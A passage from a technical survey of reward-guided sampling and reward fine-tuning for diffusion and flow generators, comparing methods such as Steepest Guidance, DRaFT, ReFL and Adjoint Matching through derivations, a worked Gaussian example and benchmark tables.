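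Training-free DOIT averaged 87.6 on the same locomotion tasks, using Lu and colleagues' pretrained action model and reward estimates. Its lead was small, and its score on one task varied by about 9 points between runs. Actions in these tasks have only three to six numbers, which favours estimators that compare a few samples.

Feng and co-workers proposed guidance matching in 2025 to learn the correction to the velocity directly. As Yu and colleagues describe it, the exact correction for a flow model is the reward-weighted average of (x_1 - x)/(1 - t) over the posterior, minus its ordinary average. For models trained on independent pairs of noise and data, this equals (m - D)/(1 - t), which is the weighted-average formula. Training adds noise to outputs x_1 from the tilted distribution and fits a network to (x_1 - x_t)/(1 - t) by squared error. Squared error causes no problem here because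 the quantity being learned is a mean.

The method requires samples from the tilted distribution, but obtaining them is the problem guidance was meant to solve. Yu and colleagues say the method is often impractical because these samples are unavailable in tasks such as image editing, and because each reward needs its own network, which has its own errors.

### Steepest Guidance

Takakura and colleagues deliberately follow the gradient that squared-error networks learn by accident. They use the same greedy rule as FMRG, the best push for a sampler that will not push again, but apply it to the expected reward and measure the penalty relative to the noise level. This gives

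push = c sigma_t^2 grad E[r(x_1) | x_t = x],

where c sets the strength. They call this Steepest Guidance. Exact guidance has grad V_t in place of c grad E[r].

Without the logarithm, the estimate can be unbiased. With k posterior samples y_i and rewards r_i, it is

grad E[r | x_t = x] ≈ t/(1 - t)^2 × (1/k) × sum over i of (r_i - r̄_i)(y_i - D),

where r̄_i is the average reward of the other samples. Subtracting r̄_i reduces the noise without adding bias. For k = 2 the sum reduces to half of (r_1 - r_2)(y_1 - y_2), the same product of differences that McAllister and colleagues use.

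The push from the softmax estimate can't exceed the spread of the samples, whereas the push from Steepest Guidance grows with the difference in reward. If one sample in a hundred reaches a much better mode, the rare batches that contain such a sample produce a push large enough to make up for the others. Takakura and colleagues tested both estimates on clusters at -3 and +3, with a reward of 10 for positive outputs. With the softmax estimate, samples sometimes landed in the wrong cluster. Steepest Guidance moved them to the right one but got the shape of the distribution wrong.

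The wrong shape is unavoidable because the method does not target the tilted distribution. Takakura and colleagues prove only that the method improves the original objective, expected reward minus KL/lambda, when c is at most 2 lambda.

A regularised version approximately restores the target. It also penalises the noisy states for departing from their unguided distribution. The penalty's gradient contains the unknown density of guided states, but a pull toward the unguided distribution combined with extra noise has the same effect. The new push is

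c sigma_t^2 (grad E[r | x_t = x] + (1/lambda) grad log p_t(x)),

and the noise level rises by a factor of sqrt(1 + 2c/lambda). With a large c, the states settle close to a density proportional to p_t exp(lambda E[r | x_t]). This is wrong partway through, but at t = 1 the output is known, E[r | x_1] equals r(x_1), and the density becomes the tilted distribution.

The running example has a closed-form answer for both versions. With a = 3, lambda = 1, exact averages and small steps, the outputs are:

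| | Mean | Standard deviation | Reward minus KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unguided | 0 | 1.00 | -10.00 |
| Steepest, c = 1 | 2.59 | 0.50 | -4.10 |
| Regularised, c = 1 | 1.70 | 0.68 | -3.71 |
| Regularised, c = 10 | 1.98 | 0.59 | -3.55 |
| Tilted distribution | 2.00 | 0.58 | -3.55 |

Takakura and colleagues prove convergence to the tilted distribution for large c, assuming the noisy states can spread quickly through their distribution. Well-separated modes slow this spreading, though the regularised version came close to the correct answer in the two-cluster test. A large c also strengthens both the push and the noise, which requires smaller steps.

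### Noise in high dimensions

A reward gradient has one number for each dimension of the output, while a reward value is a single number, so estimators that use only values have to infer the direction that increases the reward from differences among the samples and their rewards.

Suppose the posterior has the same variance in d independent directions and the reward is linear in one of them. One differentiated sample gives the exact direction. In the Steepest Guidance estimate, each of the other d - 1 directions adds noise of size 1/sqrt(k - 1) relative to the true push, for a total of

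noise / signal = sqrt((d - 1)/(k - 1)).

With k = 4, this is 1.3 for a robot action with six numbers and 74 for the 16,384-number code that Stable Diffusion v1.5 works on. Zhu and colleagues describe their M^(-1/6) rate as dimension-independent, but the rate describes how quickly the error shrinks with more samples, not how large it is to begin with.

Real image posteriors vary much more in some directions than in others, which lowers the effective dimension, and noise from separate steps partly cancels. The noise is also a combination of differences between sampled outcomes, so with good samples it mostly moves the state from one plausible picture toward another. Meta Flow Maps can supply the samples for either kind of estimator. The gradient-free estimator needs only the samples' rewards, while the gradient-based one also backpropagates through the map and the reward.

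### Results on image generators

Takakura and colleagues compared Steepest Guidance with their implementation of DOIT and with SVDD. SVDD, a 2024 method, generates several candidate next states at each step and selects among them by predicted reward, without adding a push. The table gives mean rewards over 32 images for one prompt, "A portrait photo of a golden-yellow lion". The number of posterior samples, k, was 4, except for ImageReward and PickScore on Stable Diffusion, where it was 8.

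| Model | Reward | Unguided | Steepest | DOIT | SVDD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion v1.5 | Blueness | -0.72 | -0.12 | -0.69 | -0.67 |
| | ImageReward | -0.39 | 0.86 | 0.10 | 0.68 |
| | PickScore | 20.97 | 21.90 | 21.38 | 21.84 |
| | Compressibility | -14.35 | -5.25 | -14.17 | -13.54 |
| FLUX.1-dev | Blueness | -0.33 | -0.13 | -0.29 | -0.23 |
| | ImageReward | 0.05 | 1.66 | 0.45 | 0.92 |
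| | PickScore | 21.45 | 22.62 | 22.10 | 22.42 |
| | Compressibility | -8.26 | -4.68 | -7.61 | -6.59 |

Compressibility is minus the JPEG size in units of 10,000 bytes, so the Stable Diffusion scores mean that Steepest Guidance cut the average file from about 144 to 53 kilobytes, while DOIT barely changed it. On Stable Diffusion's two preference scores, Steepest Guidance's lead over SVDD is within the uncertainty of a 32-image sample, and with two further prompts SVDD scored slightly higher on PickScore. Most of the other gaps are large.

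These scores measure how far each method can raise a reward, not how closely it matches the tilted distribution, so a method that gives up that target has an advantage. The softmax weights in DOIT limit its push no matter how large lambda is. Takakura and colleagues tried multiplying the DOIT push by up to 12 for ImageReward and up to 80 for compressibility on FLUX. The rewards rose but stayed below those of Steepest Guidance, as one would expect if scaling amplifies the noise along with the signal. More samples helped both methods, but Steepest Guidance stayed ahead at every k from 4 to 32.

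The estimates in these runs were not strictly unbiased, because the samples only approximated draws from the posterior. The FLUX runs used a Diamond Map. No such map was available for Stable Diffusion, so those runs used one-step posterior means, which are blurry.

The regularised version gave a better trade-off between blueness and ImageReward, used as a rough check that the images still matched their prompt. Steepest Guidance also extends to goals for a whole batch of images, such as variety. In one batch of eight images, rewarding variety raised the average distance between image features from 0.43 to 0.56.

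## Fine-tuning through only part of the generation process

The most direct way to fine-tune a model toward a differentiable reward is to generate an output, score it and backpropagate the score through the sampler into the weights. This requires no value function or average over the posterior. Backpropagating through every step and averaging over the starting noise gives the exact gradient of the expected reward. Most implementations backpropagate through only some of the steps to save memory or stabilise training, which biases the gradient.

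### The gradient as a sum over steps

Suppose a deterministic sampler takes N steps of size h = 1/N, each adding h b_t(x) to the state. A small change in the weights alters what every step adds, and each alteration passes through all the later steps before it reaches the output. Adding up the effects gives

gradient = sum over n of h B_n^T J_n^T grad r(x_1).

B_n is the derivative of the velocity at step n with respect to the weights, with the state held fixed. J_n is the derivative of the finished output with respect to the state after step n. J_n is the product of the factors I + h (db/dx) for the remaining steps, so it is the identity for the last step. Computing the gradient term requires a backward pass through one network call for the last step and through all N calls for the first.

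The common shortcuts change this sum in different ways:

| Method | Steps whose terms it keeps | J_n | What the reward scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full backpropagation | All | Exact | Finished output |
| DRaFT-K | Last K | Exact | Finished output |
| DRaFT-LV | Last one, averaged over re-noised copies | Exact (the identity) | Finished output and its copies |
| AlignProp | Last K, with K random | Exact | Finished output |
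| ReFL | One random late step | Not used | Posterior mean at that step |
| DRTune | A few, evenly spaced | Replaced by a number | Finished output |
| ShortFT | Those of a shorter chain | Exact for that chain | Output of the shorter chain |

*Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* (Clark, Vicol and colleagues, 2023) introduced DRaFT and its variants. DRaFT-LV adds enough fresh noise to the finished image to return it to the last step, denoises it with one model call and differentiates the reward of the result. With two such copies, training was about twice as efficient as DRaFT-1 for roughly 10% more computation. The copies reduce the random error in the last step's contribution to the gradient but provide no information about earlier steps.

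*ImageReward* (2023) introduced ReFL, which runs the sampler to a random late step without storing gradients. It then computes the posterior mean from that step, scores it, and backpropagates through the single call that produced it. *ImageReFL* (2025) gives the usual range as the last 10 steps of 40. The posterior mean is x + (1 - t) b_t(x), so its derivative with respect to the weights is (1 - t) B_n. In the full sum, the same step has a factor of h instead of 1 - t. At t = 0.8 in a 50-step sampler, 1 - t is ten times h, so one step's term stands in for all ten remaining steps. ReFL also adds the ordinary training loss to the reward, according to *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024).

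Prabhudesai and colleagues' AlignProp draws a new K between 0 and 50 for each update. DRTune, from *Deep Reward Supervisions for Tuning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024), stops the gradient at the network's input. Each step's factor I + h (db/dx) then becomes I, or a single number in samplers that also rescale the state. The terms no longer depend on one another, so DRTune can train on a few evenly spaced steps, with the first chosen at random. The drawback is the same as for guidance without the Jacobian. In the earlier Gaussian example with variances of 1 and 0.01, replacing J_n with 1 at t = 0.25 makes the narrow direction's share of the update nearly ten times too large relative to the wide one's.

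*SHORTFT* (Guo, Cui and colleagues, 2025) shortens the chain of denoising steps that the gradient passes through. It uses Hyper-SD, a four-step model distilled from Stable Diffusion 1.5, to jump across long stretches of the 50-step path, and trains the original model at the steps in between. The gradient can then reach the early steps through a short product of Jacobians. But the finished model runs all 50 original steps, and the distilled jumps don't reproduce their fine detail exactly, so the method puts the original steps back in stages during training. It also uses truncation, so it doesn't use full backpropagation throughout.

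### How truncation can reverse the direction

Ren and colleagues show that the bias of a truncated gradient is the expected sum of the terms it drops, and they warn that following the remaining terms may not increase the reward. For example, suppose that increasing one weight raises the reward by 1 through its effect at each of the first 30 steps and lowers it by 1 through its effect at each of the last 20. The weight might strengthen contrast, which could help separate objects early on but make textures harsh near the end.

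| Terms used | Estimated gradient |
|---|---|
| All 50 | +10 |
| Last 1 | -1 |
| Last 10 | -10 |
| Last 20 | -20 |
| Last 39 | -1 |
| Last 40 | 0 |
| Last K, with K random from 1 to 50 (average) | -6.9 |
| Five evenly spaced steps, multiplied by 10 | +10 |

Truncating to the final K steps lowers the weight when it should rise, for every K from 1 to 39. Keeping more steps makes the estimate worse until K reaches 20, so improving results at small K do not guarantee that the gradient is approaching the correct one.

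Random truncation doesn't remove the bias either, because the last step's term enters every update, while the first step's term enters only when K is 50. Dividing each term by its probability of being included would correct this on average, but the estimate would be noisy because the first step would contribute rarely and with a weight of 50. The published AlignProp update has no such weights. Evenly spaced steps give the right answer here because they sample both parts of the chain in proportion to their length, although DRTune would still use the wrong Jacobians.

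The reversal happens only because the steps share a weight. If each step had its own weight, truncation would give the correct gradient for the late steps' weights and leave the early steps' weights unchanged. Training would miss some improvements, but the bias would not push any weight the wrong way. ShortFT partly does this by training separate added matrices for different parts of the chain.

Ren and colleagues' own remedy, the Recursive Likelihood Ratio optimiser (RLR), estimates the missing terms without a full backward pass. It combines three parts:

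- For the last step, it backpropagates the reward as usual.
- For a randomly placed stretch of steps, it backpropagates only within the stretch. The sampler adds Gaussian noise at the end of the stretch, so the score-function identity can connect that point to the reward without differentiating the later steps.
- For the remaining steps, it adds random noise to the weights and uses the reward to judge which perturbations helped.

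They prove that the estimate is unbiased. As printed, though, the formula also includes the last step in one of the other two parts, so that step would count twice unless the implementation leaves it out there. They then removed parts of the estimator when fine-tuning Stable Diffusion 1.4. The table gives scores from two learned preference models:

| Parts used | HPSv2 | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|
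| Original model | 22.08 | 32.90 |
| Last step only | 23.66 | 60.07 |
| Last step and random stretch | 26.70 | 63.85 |
| Last step and weight noise | 27.07 | 68.35 |
| All three | 29.22 | 76.55 |

The estimates that covered the whole chain did better than those that covered only part of it.

### Conflicting measurements

Clark and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion on the same base model. They trained for 10,000 updates on HPSv2 and tested on new prompts with the same reward. These are their scores, multiplied by 100:

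| Method | HPSv2 |
|---|---|
| Original model | 26.95 |
| DRaFT-50 (full backpropagation) | 30.33 |
| DRaFT-30 | 31.16 |
| DRaFT-10 | 34.31 |
| ReFL | 34.27 |
| DRaFT-1 | 34.67 |
| DRaFT-5 | 35.00 |
| DRaFT-LV | 35.36 |

The full gradient did worst, even though each of its updates took far more computation. DRaFT-5 scored slightly higher than DRaFT-1, but DRaFT-1 gave the best reward for the computation used.

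The third set of results comes from *Diffusion-DRF* (2026), which fine-tunes Wan2.1, a text-to-video model with 1.3 billion parameters, using a frozen vision-language model as the reward. The reward model answers questions about whether the video matches its prompt, looks good and obeys physics. The sampler takes 25 steps during training. The scores come from VBench-2.0, a separate video benchmark on which the original model gets 52.99.

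| Steps differentiated | VBench-2.0 | GPU memory |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53.16 | 56 GB |
| 2 | 54.36 | 63 GB |
| 3 | 55.05 | 69 GB |
| 4 | 55.38 | 75 GB |

Results from repeated runs of the four-step version had a standard deviation of 0.26. Given that variation, fine-tuning through one step was not clearly better than no fine-tuning, and the gain from adding the fourth step was about one standard deviation.

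The image and video results are largely compatible, since a few steps did better than one in both. *Diffusion-DRF* stops at four steps because the next would need about 81 GB if memory use kept rising at the same rate, and the GPUs had 80 GB. Its results therefore can't show whether scores would fall at 10 or 25 steps, as they did for images. *EasyTune* (Tan, Weng and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern from fine-tuning a generator of human motion. DRaFT-10 scored 0.565 on how often the correct description ranked first for a generated motion, compared with 0.528 for DRaFT-50 and at most 0.533 for ReFL.

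The two benchmarks also measure different things. Clark and colleagues measured how well each method optimises the reward it was trained on. VBench-2.0 measures whether the videos improved by other standards, so a method that exploits its reward should do worse there. In training, Clark and colleagues used small added matrices (low-rank adaptation, or LoRA) and clipped large gradients, whereas *Diffusion-DRF* updates all the weights of the main network and reports the best checkpoint, which came after 1,500 updates.

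Ren and colleagues' results are harder to reconcile with the rest. When they trained Stable Diffusion 1.4 on an aesthetic score, truncated backpropagation made the reward fall, and it fell further the fewer steps they backpropagated through. They describe the outputs as degenerating into pure noise. Clark and colleagues used the same kind of reward and found that the same model learned faster with backpropagation through one step than through 50.

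Truncation alone can't explain this failure. In the ablation above, the one-step version improved on the original model without collapsing, but its HPSv2 gain was only 1.6 points. DRaFT-1 gained 7.7, slightly more than RLR's 7.1. These gains are only roughly comparable, since the two groups' scores for the original model differ by almost 5 points, which means their set-ups were different. Still, a well-tuned one-step method can evidently do much better than Ren and colleagues' version. RLR may be the better estimator, but its lead over truncation would be more convincing against a baseline that matched DRaFT's published results.

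In current practice, the number of steps to fine-tune through often depends on memory. *CRAFT* (2026) fine-tunes a large image model to reproduce particular subjects through a single step, citing both memory and stability as reasons.

### Texture, layout and shared weights

By the last few steps, a noisy image already has its layout, and only details can still change. A gradient through those steps describes how to change the velocity when the image is nearly finished to raise the reward. It contains information about colour, sharpness and texture, but not about how changing the earlier steps would have placed the objects better.

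Two experiments on fine-tuned weights show this division between early and late steps. Prabhudesai and colleagues switched off the trained matrices during different parts of sampling, and found that those used early mainly affected the content of the picture, while those used late affected fine detail. Clark and colleagues ran a similar test on weights trained by truncated backpropagation. Using the weights only in the last few steps barely changed the images. The weights had to act for at least 10 to 20 steps to make a substantial difference, and using them early also mattered. Training on the final steps had changed the network's behaviour throughout sampling, because every step uses the same weights.

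This transfer can even improve content. After fine-tuning with DRaFT-LV on a mixture of preference scores, the model nearly always followed the prompt "a raccoon washing dishes", while the original model followed it less than half the time. The last step's gradient can train the network to respond more strongly to the prompt, and this change carries over to early steps.

For layout, however, transfer is a poor substitute for a gradient that reaches the early steps. Guo and colleagues gave three methods the same budget, six hours on two GPUs, and tested two preference scores and a reward for left-right symmetry:

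| Method | Asymmetry (lower is better) | PickScore | HPSv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.853 | 20.46 | 26.91 |
| DRaFT-LV | 0.418 | 23.35 | 33.13 |
| DRTune | 0.207 | 23.22 | 32.79 |
| ShortFT | 0.138 | 24.16 | 33.88 |

DRaFT-LV was slightly better than DRTune on the preference scores but left twice as much asymmetry. Symmetry depends mainly on a picture's layout, so this is the clearest evidence that a last-step gradient is less effective at changing layout. ShortFT did best on all three measures, partly because it uses separate weights for different parts of the chain. Without them, its asymmetry was 0.187 and its HPSv2 score was 33.46.

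### Exploding and vanishing gradients

If full backpropagation gives the exact gradient, its poor results must come from how training uses that gradient. Clark and colleagues found that the gradient explodes as K grows, and *You Only Look One Step* (2025) reports the same for Stable Diffusion 1.5. Clipping gradients helped DRaFT-50 substantially but didn't close the gap, while DRaFT-1 performed almost identically at every clipping threshold from 0.001 to 1,000. Clark and colleagues' optimiser already rescales updates by the recent size of the gradients, so consistently large gradients would do little harm. Occasional huge gradients are a more likely cause, since one can outweigh many ordinary updates.

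The last step's gradient was also nearly perpendicular to the gradient through more than 30 steps. This doesn't show which gradient is more useful, because the last step's could point in an irrelevant direction, or a few unstable early terms could dominate the longer one. Noise could also explain the result, since two noisy vectors with many thousands of entries are nearly perpendicular.

Tan and colleagues report the opposite problem. In their motion generator, the factors in J_n shrink towards zero, so the product for an early step almost vanishes. Full backpropagation therefore hardly trains the early steps, even though the formula includes their terms. This can't fully explain their results, because adding 40 negligible terms to DRaFT-10 should barely have changed its score, but DRaFT-50 scored clearly lower.

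Gradients can explode in one model and vanish in another because J_n depends on the data and the direction. For Gaussian data with variance v, the product of the J_n over the whole chain is sqrt(v), so the gradient shrinks tenfold in a direction with variance 0.01 and keeps its size in a direction with variance 1. Near a boundary between modes, the product becomes very large because a tiny change in the noise can switch the output from one mode to another. Clark and colleagues also used strong classifier-free guidance, which extrapolates from the network's prediction without the prompt past its prediction with the prompt. This may make the guided prediction depend even more strongly on the state.

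EasyTune avoids the product by giving each step its own reward. After every step it scores either the noisy motion itself, with a reward model trained to judge noisy motions, or a one-step prediction of the finished motion. It updates the weights through that step alone and then discards the stored activations. Tan and colleagues compared it with the other shortcuts:

| Method | Correct description ranked first | FID (lower is better) | GPU memory |
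|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.481 | 0.473 | 15.2 GB |
| ReFL, last 10 steps | 0.533 | 0.207 | 22.1 GB |
| DRaFT-10 | 0.565 | 0.195 | 26.6 GB |
| DRaFT-50 | 0.528 | 0.197 | 37.3 GB |
| AlignProp | 0.560 | 0.266 | 30.4 GB |
| DRTune | 0.549 | 0.313 | 27.0 GB |
| EasyTune | 0.581 | 0.132 | 22.1 GB |

EasyTune was 7.3 times as fast as DRaFT at reaching the same reward. However, it maximises the average score of intermediate states rather than estimating the full gradient, so it would penalise a step that looks worse now but leads to a better result. Tan and colleagues argue that noisy motions remain easier to interpret than noisy images, so the method may not transfer as easily to image generators.

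### Over-optimisation with an exact gradient

Backpropagation maximises the expected reward with no penalty for departing from the original model. Even with an unbiased, stable gradient, the best solution is therefore to produce the highest-scoring output every time, not to sample from the tilted distribution.

The running example shows the difference. Let the sampler's output be m + s x_0, where x_0 is the starting noise and m and s are the only trainable numbers. It starts at m = 0 and s = 1, which reproduces the data, N(0, 1). With the reward -(x_1 - 3)^2, the expected reward is -(m - 3)^2 - s^2. Gradient ascent with the exact gradient gives:

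| | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0 | 1.00 |
| Stopped when the spread is correct | 1.3 | 0.58 |
| Stopped when the mean is correct | 2.0 | 0.33 |
| Trained to the end | 3.0 | 0 |
| Trained to the end with a KL penalty (lambda = 1) | 2.0 | 0.58 |

Only the last row shows the tilted distribution. During fine-tuning, the mean and spread move together along a line from the original model's values to those of a model that repeats a single output. Stopping early limits how far they move, but no stopping time gives both the right mean and the right spread.

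Prabhudesai and colleagues saw this kind of collapse with full backpropagation. Within two epochs, their model produced the same image whatever the prompt. Random truncation prevented this and gave the best results in their human evaluations. It may have helped by weakening the optimisation, since they argue that truncation biases the gradient. Shortening the gradient doesn't always prevent collapse. Clark and colleagues' truncated methods also ended up producing nearly identical high-reward images, and randomly switching off up to 95% of the reward model's units didn't prevent it. *DiT-Air* (2025) reports that HPSv2 sometimes gave very high scores to poor images when the gradient was stopped at step 25 of a 50-step sampler. Its developers relied on early stopping.

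"Collapse" therefore refers to two different failures. In Ren and colleagues' truncated runs, the reward fell and the images turned to noise, which suggests a bad gradient. In these other runs, the reward was high but the variety disappeared, as happens when training successfully maximises the expected reward. A better gradient estimate could fix the first failure but would make the second happen sooner.

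Clark and colleagues compared three ways of limiting over-optimisation. They trained on HPSv2 and checked the images with PickScore. Shrinking the trained matrices after training worked better than early stopping or a KL penalty. But their penalty compared the predictions of the fine-tuned and original models only at the last step, so the test is weak evidence about a penalty on the whole path. Adjoint methods include such a whole-path penalty in the training objective.

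The reward's own flaws also matter more as optimisation improves. DRaFT-1 raised HPSv2 scores by 7.7 points when trained on HPSv2, but by only 1.8 when trained on PickScore. Both rewards are meant to measure human preference, so much of the 7.7-point gain may be specific to HPSv2.

Liu, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Long-Text Alignment for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, traced part of the problem to how these rewards are computed. Many preference models score an image by multiplying a vector for the image with a vector for the prompt. They found that the prompt vectors all share a large common component, which rewards the same visual features whatever the prompt, so training on it makes images look alike. Overfitting persisted even with DRTune, which trains early steps, until they gave the common component less weight.

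The choice of reward also had a larger effect than the number of steps in the video experiments. Going from one differentiated step to four added 2.2 points on VBench-2.0. With PickScore as the reward, the best checkpoint scored 49.62, below the original model, and the benchmark's diversity score fell from 58.6 to 29.5. Using questions about only one aspect of the video as the reward also produced scores below the original model's, between 51.8 and 52.5. Using questions about all three aspects gave a score of 55.38 and raised diversity to 64.4, but that version still collapsed after about 3,000 updates.

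## Fine-tuning toward an approximate guidance target

Without a KL penalty, backpropagating a final reward into the weights doesn't lead to the tilted distribution. The alternative is to estimate the guidance at a noisy state and use it as a regression target. One update takes three steps:

1. Take a noisy state x at time t, either by adding noise to a finished output or from a run of the current model.
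2. Compute the original model's velocity b_ref(x) and an estimate G of grad V_t(x).
3. Train the network to output b_ref(x) + ((1 - t)/t) G.

A network trained with squared error learns the average of the targets it sees at similar states. Random errors in G therefore cancel out over training, but systematic errors remain in the weights and affect every sample the model generates afterwards. With a steered sampler, the user can reduce the bias by drawing more posterior samples on the next run, but a fine-tuned model has to be retrained.

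In the running example with a = 3 and lambda = 1, a network trained to match the original model's posterior-mean guidance reproduces the steered sampler's error. Its outputs are centred on 3.2 instead of 2, and longer training does not correct this.

### One loss for many methods

Lee, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Score Matching*, show that many fine-tuning methods minimise the same kind of loss, including some that their developers derived without any guidance target. The loss is the average over times and noisy states of

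C1(t) × ( ||s - (s_ref + gamma(t) G)||^2 + C2(t) ||s - s_old||^2 ).

Here s, s_ref and s_old are the scores of the model in training, the original model and the model before the latest update. Adding G to the score is the same as adding ((1 - t)/t) G to the velocity. The first term pulls the model both toward the guidance and back toward s_ref, and the pull toward s_ref is the KL penalty. The C2 term limits how far one update can move the model.

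The methods differ mainly in G:

| Method | Where it evaluates the reward | How it carries the reward back to the noisy state |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-Flow | Posterior mean | Jacobian of the posterior mean |
| ReFL | Posterior mean | Identity matrix |
| DRaFT-K | Finished output | Exact Jacobian for the last K steps, zero guidance before that |
| Adjoint Matching | Finished output | Jacobians of the original model |
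| Flow-GRPO | Finished output | Reward value times the noise added at that step |

With a KL penalty, setting the guidance to zero at the early steps trains the model to keep its original predictions there. But the exact target adds 2 to the original velocity even at t = 0 in the running example. DRaFT and ReFL normally have no KL penalty, which corresponds to an infinite lambda. Their regression then has no finite target, and training keeps pushing the model's predictions until someone stops it.

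The weighting gamma(t) also changes the target. VGG-Flow adds t^2 times its estimated gradient to the velocity, whereas exact guidance uses the factor (1 - t)/t. At t = 0.2 these factors are 0.04 and 4, and at t = 0.8 they are 0.64 and 0.25. Combined with the posterior-mean error, this difference makes VGG-Flow's first target in the running example about 35 times too weak at t = 0.2 and 2.9 times too strong at t = 0.8.

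Low weights at high noise are common among methods that use reward gradients. Lee and colleagues interpret them as compensating for error in the posterior-mean gradient, which is least accurate at high noise. VGG-Flow and a related method also train a small extra network that would in principle remove this bias, but Lee and colleagues found that the learned corrections were negligible in practice.

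### Which choices mattered in experiments

Lee and colleagues first compared estimators on a two-dimensional mixture of Gaussians for which they could compute the exact guidance. At high noise, a gradient taken through a one-step prediction was severely biased. Comparing the rewards of complete rollouts avoided this bias but required many more samples. When computation was limited, a shorter rollout that ended in a posterior-mean prediction sometimes gave a smaller total error than a complete one, because its lower variance outweighed the added bias. Subtracting the average reward reduced the error without extra computation.

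Lee and colleagues then modified existing gradient-based methods. These had mostly been tested on rewards for visual style, which depend on late steps. When they trained these methods on HPSv2.1 with prompts that required particular objects and arrangements, performance dropped sharply. They made the reward rise much faster on both Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and 1.5 by taking its gradient at the finished image instead of at the posterior mean, and by giving high-noise steps more weight.

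The new gradient is also approximate, because it leaves out the Jacobian between the noisy state and the finished image. The resulting bias does less harm in these tests than the one it replaces. This agrees with McAllister and colleagues' finding that the gradient at the output works better than the backpropagated one.

For methods that use only reward values, the number of samples at each step mattered most. Lee and colleagues moved samples to the high-noise steps when training for GenEval. Their model reached a score of 0.97 with roughly one-fifth as much training as TempFlow-GRPO, the method they modified. The fraction is an estimate because they took the baseline from its published curve instead of rerunning it.

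### Errors that change the final model

Some approximations change which model training converges to, while others only make training slower or noisier. To tell which kind an approximation is, suppose the model already generates the tilted distribution. Training then leaves the model unchanged if the average target equals its current prediction, and otherwise moves it away from that distribution.

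In *Newton Matching for Generative Modeling*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) call a similar property critical-point consistency, meaning that the update is zero exactly when the model's distribution equals the target. They prove that, for the exact version of their update, every step within an allowed range of sizes reduces the KL divergence from the target.

In the common loss, a wrong gamma(t) or a bias in G changes the final model, but random noise in G doesn't. C2 doesn't change it either, since its term vanishes once the model stops changing. C1 has no effect on the solution if the network can fit the target at every state and time. A real network can't fit it exactly everywhere, so C1 determines where it fits best.

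### Adjoint Matching

*Adjoint Matching* obtains its target from the control problem in the first section, which leads to the tilted distribution only under the memoryless noise schedule. Under other schedules, the joint distribution of starting noise and output becomes proportional to

p(x_0, x_1) exp(lambda r(x_1) - V_0(x_0)).

The extra term V_0(x_0) cancels any advantage that one starting noise has over another. If the sampler is deterministic, x_0 fixes x_1, so V_0(x_0) equals lambda r(x_1) and the reward has no effect. Under the memoryless schedule, V_0 is the same for every x_0 and drops out. Only the training runs need this schedule, and afterwards the model can generate with any amount of noise, including none.

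To find the target, write the sampler's drift as f(x) + sigma_t u(x), where f(x) = 2 b_ref(x) - x/t is the original drift and u is the current control. The adjoint a_t measures how a small change in the state at time t would alter lambda r(x_1) minus the penalty for the remaining pushes, with the random noise held fixed. At the end it equals lambda grad r(x_1), and going backward in time it follows

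da/dt = -(grad f)^T a - (grad u)^T (sigma_t a - u).

The first term carries the reward gradient back through the original model. The second accounts for how later pushes would change if the state changed. At the optimum, the control at each state equals the average of sigma_t a over the paths that pass through it, so sigma_t a - u averages to zero. Adjoint Matching therefore drops the second term. What remains is the lean adjoint:

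da/dt = -(grad f)^T a, with a_1 = lambda grad r(x_1).

Each training step samples a path from the current model with memoryless noise, solves the lean adjoint equation backward along that path to get a_t, and trains the velocity toward b_ref(x) + ((1 - t)/t) a_t. This target is the exact guidance formula with the lean adjoint a_t in place of grad V_t. The optimal control is provably the only critical point of the resulting loss.

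*Improved techniques for fine-tuning flow models via adjoint matching* (2026) describes the lean adjoint as a surrogate that is generally not the true gradient along the path but preserves the optimal solution. At the optimum, dropping the terms only reduces variance. Before training reaches the optimum, the average gradient also differs from that of the full adjoint, as *Adjoint Matching* acknowledges. *The Reward Was in Your Data All Along* therefore overstates the result when it says that dropping the terms only reduces variance.

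In the running example, the target corrects itself during training. The lean adjoint is -2 D' (x_1 - 3), where D' is the derivative of the original model's posterior mean and x_1 comes from the current model. At first the average x_1 is D, so the average target equals the posterior-mean push, which is too strong. As training moves the outputs toward 3, the reward gradient at those outputs shrinks, and so does the target. Once the model generates the tilted distribution, the average target is exactly grad V_t.

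The developers fine-tuned a text-to-image flow model on ImageReward and compared methods after roughly equal training time. The table gives results with deterministic sampling. ClipScore measures how well images match their prompts, and diversity is the average distance between image features. HPSv2 was not used in training.

| Method | ClipScore | HPSv2 | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 28.3 | 17.9 | 56.5 |
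| ReFL | 30.1 | 23.1 | 32.7 |
| DRaFT-1 | 31.0 | 24.4 | 27.4 |
| DRaFT-40 | 30.1 | 24.1 | 36.5 |
| Full adjoint, lambda = 12,500 | 29.5 | 21.3 | 48.4 |
| Adjoint Matching, lambda = 1,000 | 31.4 | 23.3 | 43.1 |
| Adjoint Matching, lambda = 12,500 | 31.7 | 24.5 | 37.2 |

The full and lean adjoints have the same solution at the same lambda, so the large gap between them reflects how quickly each approaches that solution. Adjoint Matching reached about the same HPSv2 score as DRaFT-1 and kept more diversity.

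However, none of these models can be close to the tilted distribution. At lambda = 1,000, that distribution should favor an image that scores 0.01 higher on ImageReward by an extra factor of about 22,000 compared with the original model. A fully trained model would have almost no variety, but the one trained at this setting kept about three-quarters of the original model's. Although the proof identifies the correct endpoint, the results depended on the amount of training.

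### The REINFORCE version

Adjoint Matching needs a differentiable reward, a stored random path and a backward solve. Bergmeister, Jegelka and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforce Adjoint Matching*, remove all three. Their method, RAM, generates an output x_1 with any sampler, scores it, and mixes it with fresh noise x_0 to make a noisy state, as in ordinary training. The target for the velocity is

b_ref(x_t) + lambda r(x_1) × ((x_1 - x_0) - b(x_t)),

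where b is the current model's velocity, treated as a constant. If an output scores well, the target moves toward the velocity that leads to it. Each output yields eight noisy states, so the sampling and scoring are spread over eight training examples.

Tilting changes which outputs are likely but not how noise is added to a given output. Mixing in fresh noise therefore produces the right noisy states at the start of training and at the optimum, though not necessarily in between. By the same test as before, this shortcut doesn't change the solution.

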